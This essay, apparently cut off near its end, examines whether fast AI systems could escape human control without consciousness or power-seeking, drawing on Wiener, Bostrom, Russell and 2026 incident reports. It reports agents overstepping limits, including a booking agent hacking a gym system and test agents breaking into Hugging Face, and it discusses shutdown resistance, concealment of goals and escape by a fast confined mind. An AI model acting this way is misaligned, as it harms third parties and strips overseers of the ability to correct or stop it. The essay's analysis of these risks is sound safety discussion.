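# Could fast, moderately smarter AI systems escape human control without any human-like awakening?

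## What is the claim, and what counts as losing control?

The argument from speed holds that people could lose control of artificial intelligence (AI) if systems that work much faster than people, and somewhat better, complete consequential work before anyone understands it well enough to intervene. The systems need not be conscious or want power. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made an early and fairly complete version of this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960).

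### Wiener's argument and Samuel's reply

Wiener rejected the assumption that nothing can come out of a machine which people have not put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. He granted that people may in principle eventually understand every element of any machine's behaviour, but this may take longer than the machine takes to do the work, possibly by years or generations. Over a limited range of operations, the machines of 1960 already acted far faster and more precisely than people did. They could therefore outperform people at a task without exceeding human intelligence, and might finish it long before anyone understood how they had done it. Criticism at that point may be entirely correct, but it comes too late to change what the machine did.

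The argument is about information as well as reaction speed. People control a machine through feedback, by observing what it does and acting on what they observe. Wiener compared losing that feedback to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient with healthy muscles and motor nerves cannot stand up because he cannot sense the position of his limbs. An operator with a working off switch has the same problem if she cannot tell when to use it. Wiener also gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from stock he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

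Two terms describe what went wrong there. Response delay is the time from an event to when a correction takes effect, including the time needed to notice, understand, decide and act. Effective oversight is supervision by people who have the information, time, authority and means to change what a system does. The factory owner had the authority and the means throughout, but he ran out of time because he lacked the information.

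Wiener's argument did not depend on machines being highly intelligent. He expected that the brain would remain better than the machine at some level of reasoning for a long time. He concluded that if people use a machine that acts too fast and too irrevocably for them to interfere, they "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

One of Wiener's examples was a checkers program from International Business Machines (IBM) that could outplay its programmer, Arthur Samuel, after ten to twenty hours of practice. Samuel replied in *Science* that September, and Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the core of his reply. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, produces only what people put into it. He argued that its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or "subsidiary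 intentions derived from these" under rules the programmer specified. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, still judged the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In later comments on another of Wiener's papers, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he wrote of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

Samuel's reply is about where a machine's behaviour comes from. It has some force against the more colourful parts of Wiener's article, with their genies and magic talismans, but it doesn't answer the point about time. Every instruction in the bottle factory came from the owner, and he still went bankrupt. Samuel's own phrase about subsidiary intentions gives some support to the point about time, because the program derives these intentions by rule, at its own pace, and a programmer has to work out what one is before objecting to it.

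Samuel's account is also dated in one respect, because he could speak of rules specified in advance, whereas developers now train AI systems on data and rewards and discover much of the resulting behaviour afterwards. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations (UN) General Assembly set up, explains in its September 2026 brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* how training can produce goals that conflict with what people intended. Misalignment is this difference between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend.

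The difference matters more once the system is an agent, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software tools such as a web browser or an email account. Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* recounts the case of an Australian man who reportedly asked an agent to get him into a full Pilates class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system, booked further ahead than the rules allowed and cancelled another customer's reservation. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that the defining feature of such agents is that they keep working after the user walks away, even while the user sleeps. Samuel would be right that the goal came from the man, but the man would have learned of the method only afterwards.

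### The argument in four premises

Wiener wrote about one machine and one operator. A newer version widens the argument to whole societies. In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, published in 2024 by a group that researches the long-run effects of AI, Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set it out in four premises ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future):

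1. Advances in AI may bring very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. Faster change leaves people with less meaningful control, because they need time to make choices that are better than random.
3. Events could move so fast that people play a negligible part in them.
4. If people do not keep taking part in choosing the future, the future is likely to be bad by human standards.

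The three writers use "control" to mean fairly ordinary things: noticing a problem while it is small, adjusting course, preparing for what one can foresee, and understanding a situation before choosing a response. They also return to the example of the car, whose stopping distance includes the distance it covers while the driver reacts. Even perfect brakes would not shorten that part.

"Speed" has four senses in this argument. AI systems may act much faster than the people whose work they take over, which is Wiener's case. Developers may bring out new AI systems much faster than engineers brought out earlier technologies of similar importance. AI may help produce other inventions, such as weapons, unusually fast. And technological change may alter society faster than it used to. One kind of speed can occur without another. For example, a bank could run one very fast agent for years while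 the technology around it stayed the same, or a laboratory could release a stronger model every month that works only at the pace of a conversation.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, and its speed refers to how long the transition takes. Many accounts of a short takeoff rely on recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith as saying that the less calendar time there is between the first serious warning signs and highly capable agents, the less of that evidence can inform research and decisions. Rapid social change raises a separate concern about structural risk, which arises from incentives and interactions among many actors rather than from a single malfunction or malicious act.

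Two of the first three premises are about what "may" or "could" happen, so together the three support a possibility but give no estimate of its likelihood. Grace, Young and Hart list several doubts about the argument. It is unclear that AI will accelerate events more than other technologies have. AI will probably also speed up the detection of dangers and the response to them. Anyone who predicts something as rare as the destruction of humanity should carry a heavy burden of proof. And the argument seems to count against a wide range of technologies, including many that turned out to be harmless. The last doubt is fair, and Wiener's examples support it, since his reasoning applies to a car and a bottle factory, neither of which threatens civilisation. If AI is different, it must be because of how many kinds of work it can do at high speed and how much depends on that work.

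The premise that a future without human steering would be bad is the least secure of the four. AI Impacts raises the objection that deliberate steering may have little to do with whether civilisations survive. The objection has some merit. Nobody planned the growth of cities or of world trade, and societies have come through plagues and wars with leaders who understood little of what was happening. If nobody was steering before, losing human steering would do less harm than the argument supposes.

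Prices, elections and customs reflect the choices of very many people, even though no one directs the whole. If AI systems made most of those choices instead, this diffuse human influence would shrink along with deliberate influence. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control, describes a related argument made by Jan Kulveit and colleagues in 2025. According to that argument, even incremental improvements in AI could gradually erode human influence over the systems that govern collective life, without any coordinated bid for power by machines.

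Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, objects to the loss of control itself, regardless of its consequences. In an interview in Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, he describes agency as the capacity that lets people pursue everything else they value, and he suspects that giving it up might feel like a convenience. This objection may not persuade people who care only about comfort and survival. For them, how bad it would be to lose control depends on the goals of the systems that take over.

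Wiener's older argument assumes less. He claimed that once people could no longer correct events, the outcome would depend entirely on the purpose they had put in at the start. He did not claim that the outcome would be bad. That premise is necessary for forecasting catastrophe, but not for asking whether people could lose control.

### How much smarter is "moderately smarter"?

*Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group, summarises the three forms of superintelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it does best on tasks that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much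 as people can do things that other animals cannot. It need not be any faster at ordinary human tasks.

The three forms suit different work. According to the post, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a single fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel would be only a little faster than one. Groups also have to spend time and effort communicating, and large organisations often move more slowly than their own members. Bostrom thought each form could eventually produce the others, so all three have the same "indirect reach" even though they start out good at different things.

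A speed ratio is how many times faster than a person a system does the same mental work. It measures speed superintelligence, not quality. "Moderately smarter" refers to quality, at a level well below quality superintelligence. Such a system is better than most experts at many tasks, but teams of experts could still understand its work if they had the time. Many copies working together would also have some degree of collective superintelligence.

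That last condition, about the time experts would need, is why this case should be considered separately from the more familiar one of a quality superintelligence. People would eventually follow a moderately smarter system's reasoning and lack only the time to do so, whereas they might never follow a quality superintelligence's reasoning, however long they studied it. Wiener granted the first situation in 1960, in which people can understand the machine sooner or later.

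A system that fails at simple tasks is not yet a speed superintelligence, since Bostrom's term covers everything a human mind can do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) called the abilities of leading systems "jagged", meaning excellent at some difficult work but unreliable at counting objects in a picture or recovering from basic errors in a long task. The argument from speed can hold despite some of these weaknesses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that control may become inadequate without AI surpassing people in every domain, if institutions deploy more limited systems widely enough or connect them to important decisions.

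### Definitions and grades of lost control

Experts do not agree on what losing control means. One policy practitioner told Bollinger and colleagues that the term was "poorly defined to date". It would technically cover both a chatbot that gets round one of its own restrictions and a superintelligent agent that gathers resources across the world and resists shutdown.

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted by Bollinger and colleagues, has a demanding definition of loss of control, in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining ...". The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, classifies loss of control as a malfunction, alongside reliability problems, and treats risks to human autonomy separately as systemic risks. This division suits the case of a single runaway system better than the argument from speed, because a society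 could lose control of events while each AI system worked as designed.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control more broadly in its September brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Under its definition, control is lost when humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". Unlike the safety report's definition, the panel's does not mention whether control can be regained, so an episode that ends after a week can count. The word "reliably" broadens the definition further, since people who stopped a system once by luck would not have had reliable control of it.

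Neither definition mentions time, though stopping a system is of little use once the damage is done. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review opinion article on military uses, proposes a definition that includes it. Control has failed for an operation when accountable people cannot prevent, interrupt or contain actions outside the system's authority within the time the mission requires, whatever the system may have intended. For the argument from speed, then, loss of control is best understood as people being unable to direct, limit or stop a system in time to change the outcome.

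The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cautions that the problem is "not only a question of speed", because agents may come to understand their safeguards and plan around them. Giving supervisors more time would help less against a system that conceals what it is doing. The panel's brief responds to an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, did not include speed among the three conditions he said came together there: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

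Even with time included, the definition covers very different outcomes, which fall into three grades. The mildest is late correction, in which people regain direction of the system only after it has done something they would have prevented. The July incident is an example. Agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on the 19th. The delay can be much shorter. When the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a test on 28 July, Eurasia Review reports, its staff ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. By then, agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, though the institute found no resulting harm.

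A more serious case is an episode that nobody can correct while it lasts. The Eurasia Review article describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the order, but a second agent, to which the system had delegated part of the work, keeps issuing changes until the deadline for safe cancellation has passed. No one could have stopped that operation, but the army could still repair the damage afterwards and do without the system in future. Bollinger and colleagues describe a scale with a related category from Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Apollo uses "bounded" loss of control for severe damage that is difficult but not impossible to contain, and "strict" loss of control for events that are maximally severe and permanent.

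Permanent loss is the third grade. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as a state in which humanity has lost both meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic means of regaining it. They add that people might live on in this state, even prosperously. A high speed ratio directly explains why a correction might come late and, with further assumptions, why it might never come during an episode. It does not by itself make the loss permanent. For that, people must also lose the ability to rebuild their control afterwards, which depends more on how much they have come to rely on the systems than on speed.

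Evidence for one grade is therefore weak evidence for the next, as Sienicki and Sienicki stress about every step towards catastrophe. Much of the public disagreement over the 2026 incidents is easier to follow once we know which grade each speaker means. According to Hindustan Times, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, and cited the agents that had taken over part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. Thickstun told Anadolu that the scenario in which AI rapidly grows more capable until humans can no longer control it did not seem to have happened. These statements can both be true, because Russell was talking about episodes that people ended and Thickstun about one that they could not end.

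## Must an AI be conscious or want power to escape human control?

In films, a machine that escapes human control has usually "woken up" first. The phrase conflates three different things. A system may have experiences, so that being it feels like something. It may pursue goals, choosing actions by whether they lead to some result and adjusting them when circumstances change. And it may hide its goals from its makers, for example by behaving well only while they are watching.

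Consciousness, pursuit of a goal and concealment can each occur without the others. A mouse probably has experiences, but nobody thinks it is concealing a plan. A chess program works towards checkmate in every game without hiding anything, and few people believe that it feels anything. Concealment may not require consciousness either. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025), a commentary on obedient and rebellious machines, gives the example of training a system on people's ratings of its answers. This can produce a system that is very good at winning approval, whether or not its answers are true.

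Academic writers often blur these distinctions. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. A considerable proportion tied loss of control to consciousness, sentience, autonomy or similar states. One predicted that AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its own mortality, and another divided the future into before and after machines become self-conscious. The reviewers complain that these writers tend to assume machine consciousness without showing how it would arise. The criticism is fair, but it does not apply to an argument that never mentions consciousness.

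### Defining capability by results

In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, VanRullen (2025) argues that people who expect danger from conscious machines are confusing consciousness with intelligence. He defines consciousness as subjective experience and, following the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

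That definition doesn't refer to what the agent feels. An examiner can apply it by setting tasks and recording the results, just as chess players rate a program by the games it wins. However, a few tests may not represent a wide range of environments. Bareis and colleagues cite critics of benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, who object to inferring general ability from scores in narrow domains. More varied tests would help with that problem, but knowing whether the system had experiences would not.

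VanRullen then imagines a method that makes an existing AI system conscious and changes nothing else about it. He says the result would be a conscious entity with the intelligence of a cockroach, a mouse or possibly a parrot, and that it is hard to see how this could suddenly lead to doomsday. His low estimate of AI systems' intelligence looks doubtful, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face eight months after he wrote. But the thought experiment works equally well with a capable system, because consciousness alone would not give it new ways to do harm. VanRullen also quotes Stuart Russell's example of analysing a program and finding that it will destroy the human race. Learning that the program would also be conscious when it ran would not change the prediction.

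This reasoning assumes that a system's experiences make no difference to what it can do or tries to do. VanRullen calls that a first approximation and describes several indirect ways consciousness might matter. It could lower the risk, because a conscious system might feel empathy and be reluctant to hurt people. At least two companies have made artificial consciousness a goal partly for this reason, although humans are conscious and still invented nuclear weapons. Consciousness could also accompany higher risk if some advanced abilities, such as general reasoning, require it. Developers racing for those abilities would then build conscious systems, deliberately or not. VanRullen calls this possibility "conscious supremacy", by analogy with the advantage quantum computers may have over ordinary ones.

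Mistakes about whether an AI is conscious could also do damage. People who wrongly believe a chatbot is conscious might harm themselves or others for its supposed benefit. If people treated a conscious system as a mindless tool, it might turn on them for mistreating it.

None of these possibilities gives supervisors more time. A fast system deeply sympathetic to people could still misunderstand what they needed and finish before they could explain. If conscious supremacy is true, the most dangerous systems will be conscious, but the danger will still come from the abilities that consciousness made possible.

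### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle argued that the absence of consciousness removed the danger, in an October 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books. In his view, computers have no real beliefs or desires, and people only design them to behave as if they did. He held that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, did not literally play chess, because it was not conscious of playing. Fear of a maliciously motivated superintelligence therefore assumes real malice, which he thought required consciousness. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), quotes his conclusion that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency".

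Searle granted that behaviour is enough for many purposes, asking who cares whether a computer is conscious if it can fly aeroplanes, drive cars and win at chess. Hibbard (2014) used this concession against him in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, pointing out that computers that drive cars and fly aeroplanes certainly endanger people, and that Google had gone to great efforts to make its self-driving cars safe. Google's engineers did not first have to establish whether the cars had motives.

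MIRI makes the same point with a giant chessboard, on which Deep Blue directs a robotic knight that can crush anyone in its way. A person trapped on the board would want to know which positions Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so, but would not care whether it really "plays". Words such as "goal" and "belief" can serve as shorthand for what the machine does, and dropping them changes no prediction. Bostrom had also called his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience, so Searle was attacking a premise Bostrom had not used.

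Tamlyn Hunt, a philosopher who studies consciousness, replies more bluntly in Scientific American's *Here's Why AI May Be Extremely Dangerous* that a nuclear bomb can kill millions without being conscious. The comparison shows only that something can cause harm without being conscious, since people choose when and where to drop a bomb. An agent chooses many of its own steps, so Deep Blue is the better comparison.

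Supervisors who need to stop a fast system are in the same position whether its goals are real or only apparent. For this reason, Samuel's earlier point that a machine has no will does not refute Wiener. Searle may well be right about minds, and if so, "malicious" is the wrong word for any computer and the blame belongs with whoever built or used it. But his view would matter for control only if machines without understanding could not do the tasks, and he had already conceded that they can fly, drive and play chess.

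### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

Other critics accept that machines can pursue goals but deny that they would seek power. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in a passage that MIRI quotes, wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He thought that people who predicted a robot takeover were projecting an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, gave an evolutionary version of this objection. They argued that people associate intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social dominance, but that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. They pointed to orangutans, which are among the most intelligent animals but live largely solitary lives.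 They also argued that AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on an island. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, an agent with a goal that lies in the future has a better chance of achieving it if the agent still exists then, so it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even if it places no value on its own survival. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom adds that a machine that calculates decimals of pi would often have a reason to acquire as many resources as it could.

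The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made a similar argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which begins with a chess-playing robot that he says will be dangerous unless its designers take special precautions. A robot that is off wins no games, so it will resist being turned off. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he adds that the robot needs computing power and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it will develop subgoals of acquiring both. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives". Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an inner urge. He notes that people normally fill out their tax returns because they have good reasons to, rather than because they have a drive to do it.

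After LeCun and Zador's article appeared, Russell put the argument into a small mathematical model in an online exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A robot receives a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and no reward for anything else. There is a small probability *p* that a person will switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Its expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses the button first. Pressing is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero, even though nobody gave the robot any hatred or survival instinct.

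LeCun answered that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards. In the model, a penalty *c* for pressing the button lowers the reward for pressing to 1 − *c*, so the robot does not press it whenever *c* is larger than *p*. This works if the designers know about the button. Russell's concern is that they cannot list in advance everything people value, so some harmful actions will carry no penalty. LeCun replied that people could add new terms to the objective later or physically attack the machine, and that a second machine built to neutralise it would win. Zador added that a robot that attacked people would risk retaliation, so attacking might be a poor way to get coffee.

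Alex Turner (TurnTrout), who later worked on the mathematics of power-seeking, found the whole debate confused. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, he argues that the participants should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy for the objectives a system may have, or that a system learns to seek power in training. He also warns that reward shapes a system during training and should not be mistaken for the system's goal. These are good criticisms. Russell's model proves that disabling a person can be the best policy, but it does not establish how often training produces systems that behave this way.

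The argument from speed does not depend on the answer. Instrumental convergence explains why a machine might resist correction, but a machine that never resisted could still finish acting before people could correct it. LeCun himself came close to this point when he wrote that objectives must be open to change "quickly when issues surface". Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is also a weaker guide to moderately smarter systems than to the superintelligence he had in mind, because he expects agents to recognise their instrumental reasons more reliably as they become more intelligent.

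### Losing control to obedient systems

People could lose control of an AI system by giving it a faulty instruction, even if every system had only the aims its owners gave it, hid nothing and let its owners switch it off at any time. A Brookings commentary contrasts two film computers. HAL 9000, in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills its crew by following the logic of its mission, while Skynet, in the *Terminator* films, attacks humanity to preserve itself. The commentary treats obedience as the greater danger, but its real-world examples are too brief to establish this.

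Russell explains how obedience can go wrong in a passage that MIRI reproduces. When a machine's objective depends on only *k* of the *n* variables it affects, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about some of those. Unsold stock was such a variable in Wiener's bottle factory, where nothing had malfunctioned. Defective code can have a similar effect. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes because its algorithms, which had no malicious purpose, very efficiently did something the programmers had not intended.

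Systems that are harmless separately can also interact badly. Imagine that two online shops sell the same rare book and let software set the price. The first shop has the better reputation and always charges 10% more than its rival. The second always charges 2% less than the first. Each rule makes sense for the shop that uses it, and an inspector who examined either program alone would find nothing wrong. But together the rules multiply the price by 1.10 × 0.98, or 1.078, in every round. Ten rounds more than double the price, and a hundred multiply it by about 1,800. If the programs update once a day, the owners have more than a week to notice before the price doubles, but if they update once a second, all hundred rounds take less than two minutes.

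In a 2019 essay, the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe observed that people usually sort the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse, and so look mainly at the last step before the harm, such as the system that failed or the person who abused it. They argued for also examining structural risk, which comes from how a technology changes the situation and incentives of everyone affected by it. To prevent the runaway price, for instance, somebody would have to look at both shops together, and neither owner has much reason to do so. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, LeCun similarly described the design of good objectives as partly a problem of controlling "complex dynamical systems composed of many agents in interaction". He took this as evidence that the problem has nothing to do with AI in particular. The problem is older than AI, but it can become harder when the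 interactions speed up.

People can also lose control by delegating work and never taking it back. Suppose a shipping company lets a system plan its routes, and its plans are better than the staff's. Over the following years, the planners retire, customers come to expect faster deliveries and rival companies adopt similar systems. The managers can still switch the system off, but they could not deliver the goods without it, even though nobody ever decided to give up control. Speed makes the work harder to take back. If the system makes in an hour the decisions that would take the old staff a month, nobody can do the job by hand while engineers repair the software.

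Russell and LeCun disagreed about a real case of this kind. LeCun said in 2019 that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell replied that the company had therefore put the wrong objective into a system that connected with billions of people for hours every day. He added that "we cannot switch it off" because the platform belonged to a corporation designed to maximise profit. The case gives each of them some support. Facebook corrected its objective, so the delegation was reversible, but billions of people had already used the platform under the old one.

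Hibbard expects competition to make people careless about such dangers. Bareis and colleagues criticize existential-risk research, but their view is fairly close to this version of the argument. They ask researchers to spend less time on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how societies come to depend on AI.

### What "speed alone" leaves out

Something other than speed went wrong in each of these cases. A rough calculation separates the effect of speed from the effect of the errors themselves. If a system takes *v* actions an hour, a fraction *e* of them are harmful errors, each error does damage *h*, and the response delay is *D* hours, then the damage before a correction takes effect is about *v* × *e* × *h* × *D*.

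Suppose a system performs 1,000 actions an hour, and one in every 10,000 is an error that does $500 of damage. If its supervisors need ten hours to correct it, they can expect one error and $500 of damage. A system a hundred times faster, with the same error rate and supervisors, would make a hundred errors and do $50,000 of damage. To keep the damage at $500, its developers would have to cut the error rate to one in a million, or its supervisors would have to correct it within six minutes.

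If *e* is zero, the damage is zero at any speed. A system that paused before every consequential action and waited for informed approval would also do little harm, because its supervisors could catch errors before they took effect. Speed multiplies errors and removes the chance to correct them, but it does not cause them, so "speed alone" is misleading if it suggests that a fast system would be dangerous even if it made no mistakes. However, a system that asked about everything would work only as fast as the people who answered.

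The calculation treats errors as separate events whose harms add up. When a single error would be irreversible, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one before anyone intervenes. If errors are independent, that chance is about 63% for the slower system over ten hours and close to 100% for the faster one.

Speed can also reduce errors. A system that works a hundred times faster than a person could do every task ten times, compare the results and still finish in a tenth of the person's time. This would catch occasional slips but not a faulty instruction, because the system would check every result against the same wrong objective.

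The original error may be ordinary, such as a programmer leaving a defect in trading software or two shopkeepers not knowing each other's pricing rules. LeCun accepts that there will be mistakes with AI, as with any new technology, and recalls that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts. He and Zador also listed failures in life-critical applications among the real risks of AI. But LeCun denies that such mistakes are likely to threaten humanity, because he believes that an existential threat has to be designed as one. An ordinary error is far from catastrophic when it affects the price of a book, but it could do much more damage in a system that ran a power grid or a country's payments. Engineers could learn from the early jetliners because each crash was limited and airlines could ground the other aircraft during the investigation. Ordinary errors in a fast AI system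 would be equally manageable only if the first ones were survivable and people could stop the system while they found out what went wrong.

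## Why would people seem motionless to a fast AI, and how fast are AI systems now?

The faster an AI system is relative to people, the more it can do while they work out what went wrong. Several writers have described how people would look to a much faster observer, in examples that assume the observer is from ten thousand to about sixty billion times as fast. Measured ratios are far smaller. The fastest frontier model with a published speed writes about a hundred times as fast as a person reads, and agents' speed advantage over people on whole tasks is smaller still.

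### Thought experiments about slow humans

The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines, physically or with rules, and examine their results before using them. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used the difference in speed to argue against this proposal. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge argues that over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. If a master took ten seconds to answer a question, the prisoner would have nearly four months to plan the next one.

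Vinge called a mind like the prisoner's, which is faster than his masters' but no cleverer, "weak superhumanity". He expected "strong superhumanity" to matter more, and asked whether running a dog's mind at high speed for a thousand years of thought would produce any human insight. It probably wouldn't, which suggests that speed multiplies whatever ability a mind already has. The argument from speed is stronger for moderately smarter AI systems than for a dog, because they can already do much of the work that experts do.

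Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) puts all of humanity in the prisoner's position. Stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit a second, and after six weeks the bits form a picture. The next picture arrives ten years later. People eventually conclude that they live in a computer simulation, and that the pictures are frames of a video from the rather unintelligent aliens who run it. They persuade the aliens to give them internet access, solve the aliens' version of the protein-folding problem and trick one of them into mixing the contents of vials that arrive by post. The mixture produces tiny machines, which let humanity act in the aliens' world at a reasonable speed. All this takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the aliens.

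Those figures imply a ratio of about 60 billion. The story is fairly consistent with this ratio, since ten years between frames would be about five thousandths of a second for the aliens, a plausible interval for a video camera. But Yudkowsky's humans have an average IQ of 140, and a whole civilisation works on the problem. His stated moral concerns how much a mind can infer from very little data. The story therefore combines all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence and shows little about what speed alone would achieve.

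In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom chose a much lower ratio, 10,000 times human speed. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes the passage, which is about a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software. The emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, it could watch the cup sink towards the carpet "over the course of several hours", with time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap.

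An object dropped from a height of *h* metres takes √(2*h*/*g*) seconds to land, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared, so a teacup takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre. To an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed, that would seem like about 75 minutes. For the fall to seem to last three hours, the friend would have to drop the cup from nearly six metres, or the emulation would have to run at about 24,000 times human speed. Bostrom overstates how long the fall would seem to last, but this does little harm to his point. His example of writing a thesis in an afternoon is more realistic, because four hours would give the emulation about four and a half years of uninterrupted work.

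Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, found that when he told people one story of how AI might go wrong, they thought of a way to prevent that particular story and stopped worrying. So he first showed them a slow-motion video of a train stopping at a station, in which the people on the platform look almost like statues. He then asked them to imagine AI systems making decisions all over the world ten million times faster than people, so that one calendar year would be ten million years for the systems. He suggested that people would be like plants or rocks to such systems. He tried the comparison on about 30 people, half of whom saw the video, and thought that those who saw it spent longer coming up with ideas of their own. This informal trial tested persuasion and is no evidence that the ratio is right.

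The film also slows events down much less than the words that go with it describe. One reader calculated from the frame rates (1,300 frames a second in the camera and 50 on the screen) that it slows them down 26 times. Slowed down ten million times, the 4.6 seconds of real time it shows would last almost a year and a half.

The table gives the equivalent durations at three lower ratios.

| Human time | At 10 times human speed | At 100 times | At 10,000 times |
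|---|---|---|---|
| A reaction (0.25 seconds) | 2.5 seconds | 25 seconds | 42 minutes |
| A ten-minute review | 1 hour 40 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes | 69 days |
| A working day (8 hours) | 3.3 days | 33 days | 9 years |
| A week | 10 weeks | 1.9 years | 192 years |

Each entry in the table is the time a person would need to do the same amount of mental work at ordinary speed, without stopping to eat or sleep, so nothing in it requires the system to experience time. Someone who worked 40 hours a week would take longer. For example, the 33 days in the third row are 800 hours, which would take that person 20 weeks.

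Human reflexes are still of some use against a system that works ten times faster than a person, because a reaction time of a quarter of a second gives it the equivalent of only two and a half seconds. But institutional delays matter even at that speed. If a committee meets once a week, the system could do ten weeks of work between meetings.

### Where the factor of ten million comes from

Critch's figure of ten million compares a processor's clock speed with a neuron's firing rate. A 1-gigahertz processor goes through a billion cycles a second, while a neuron can fire about 100 times a second. *Superintelligence 5* reports the same factor from Bostrom's book, along with an estimate that digital components could communicate about two million times faster than neurons.

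The figure is rough even as a comparison of components. One of Critch's readers put the fastest neurons at about 1,000 firings a second and the typical neuron at about one, so the ratio would range from a million to a billion depending on the neuron chosen. Another noted that the brain locates sounds using timing differences of a few millionths of a second, which is far finer than 100 firings a second would suggest.

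A more serious problem is that a thought takes many neuron firings, and a language model needs many clock cycles to produce a word. The brain has billions of neurons working at the same time, so it can do a great deal in a few slow steps. A language model generates text one token (a short chunk of text) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. To produce each token, the processor has to fetch the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, from memory. The newsletter essay *Cerebras* explains that this makes memory speed, rather than computing power, the bottleneck.

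*What will GPT 2030 look like* (2023), a forecast by machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, provides the figures for an example. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters. An Nvidia A100 chip can read about 2,039 gigabytes a second, so at one byte per parameter it can read the whole model and produce a token about 12 times a second. Its clock runs at 1.4 billion cycles a second, or more than a hundred million cycles per token. Engineers can produce tokens faster by spreading a model over many chips or using faster memory, but neither comes close to one token per cycle.

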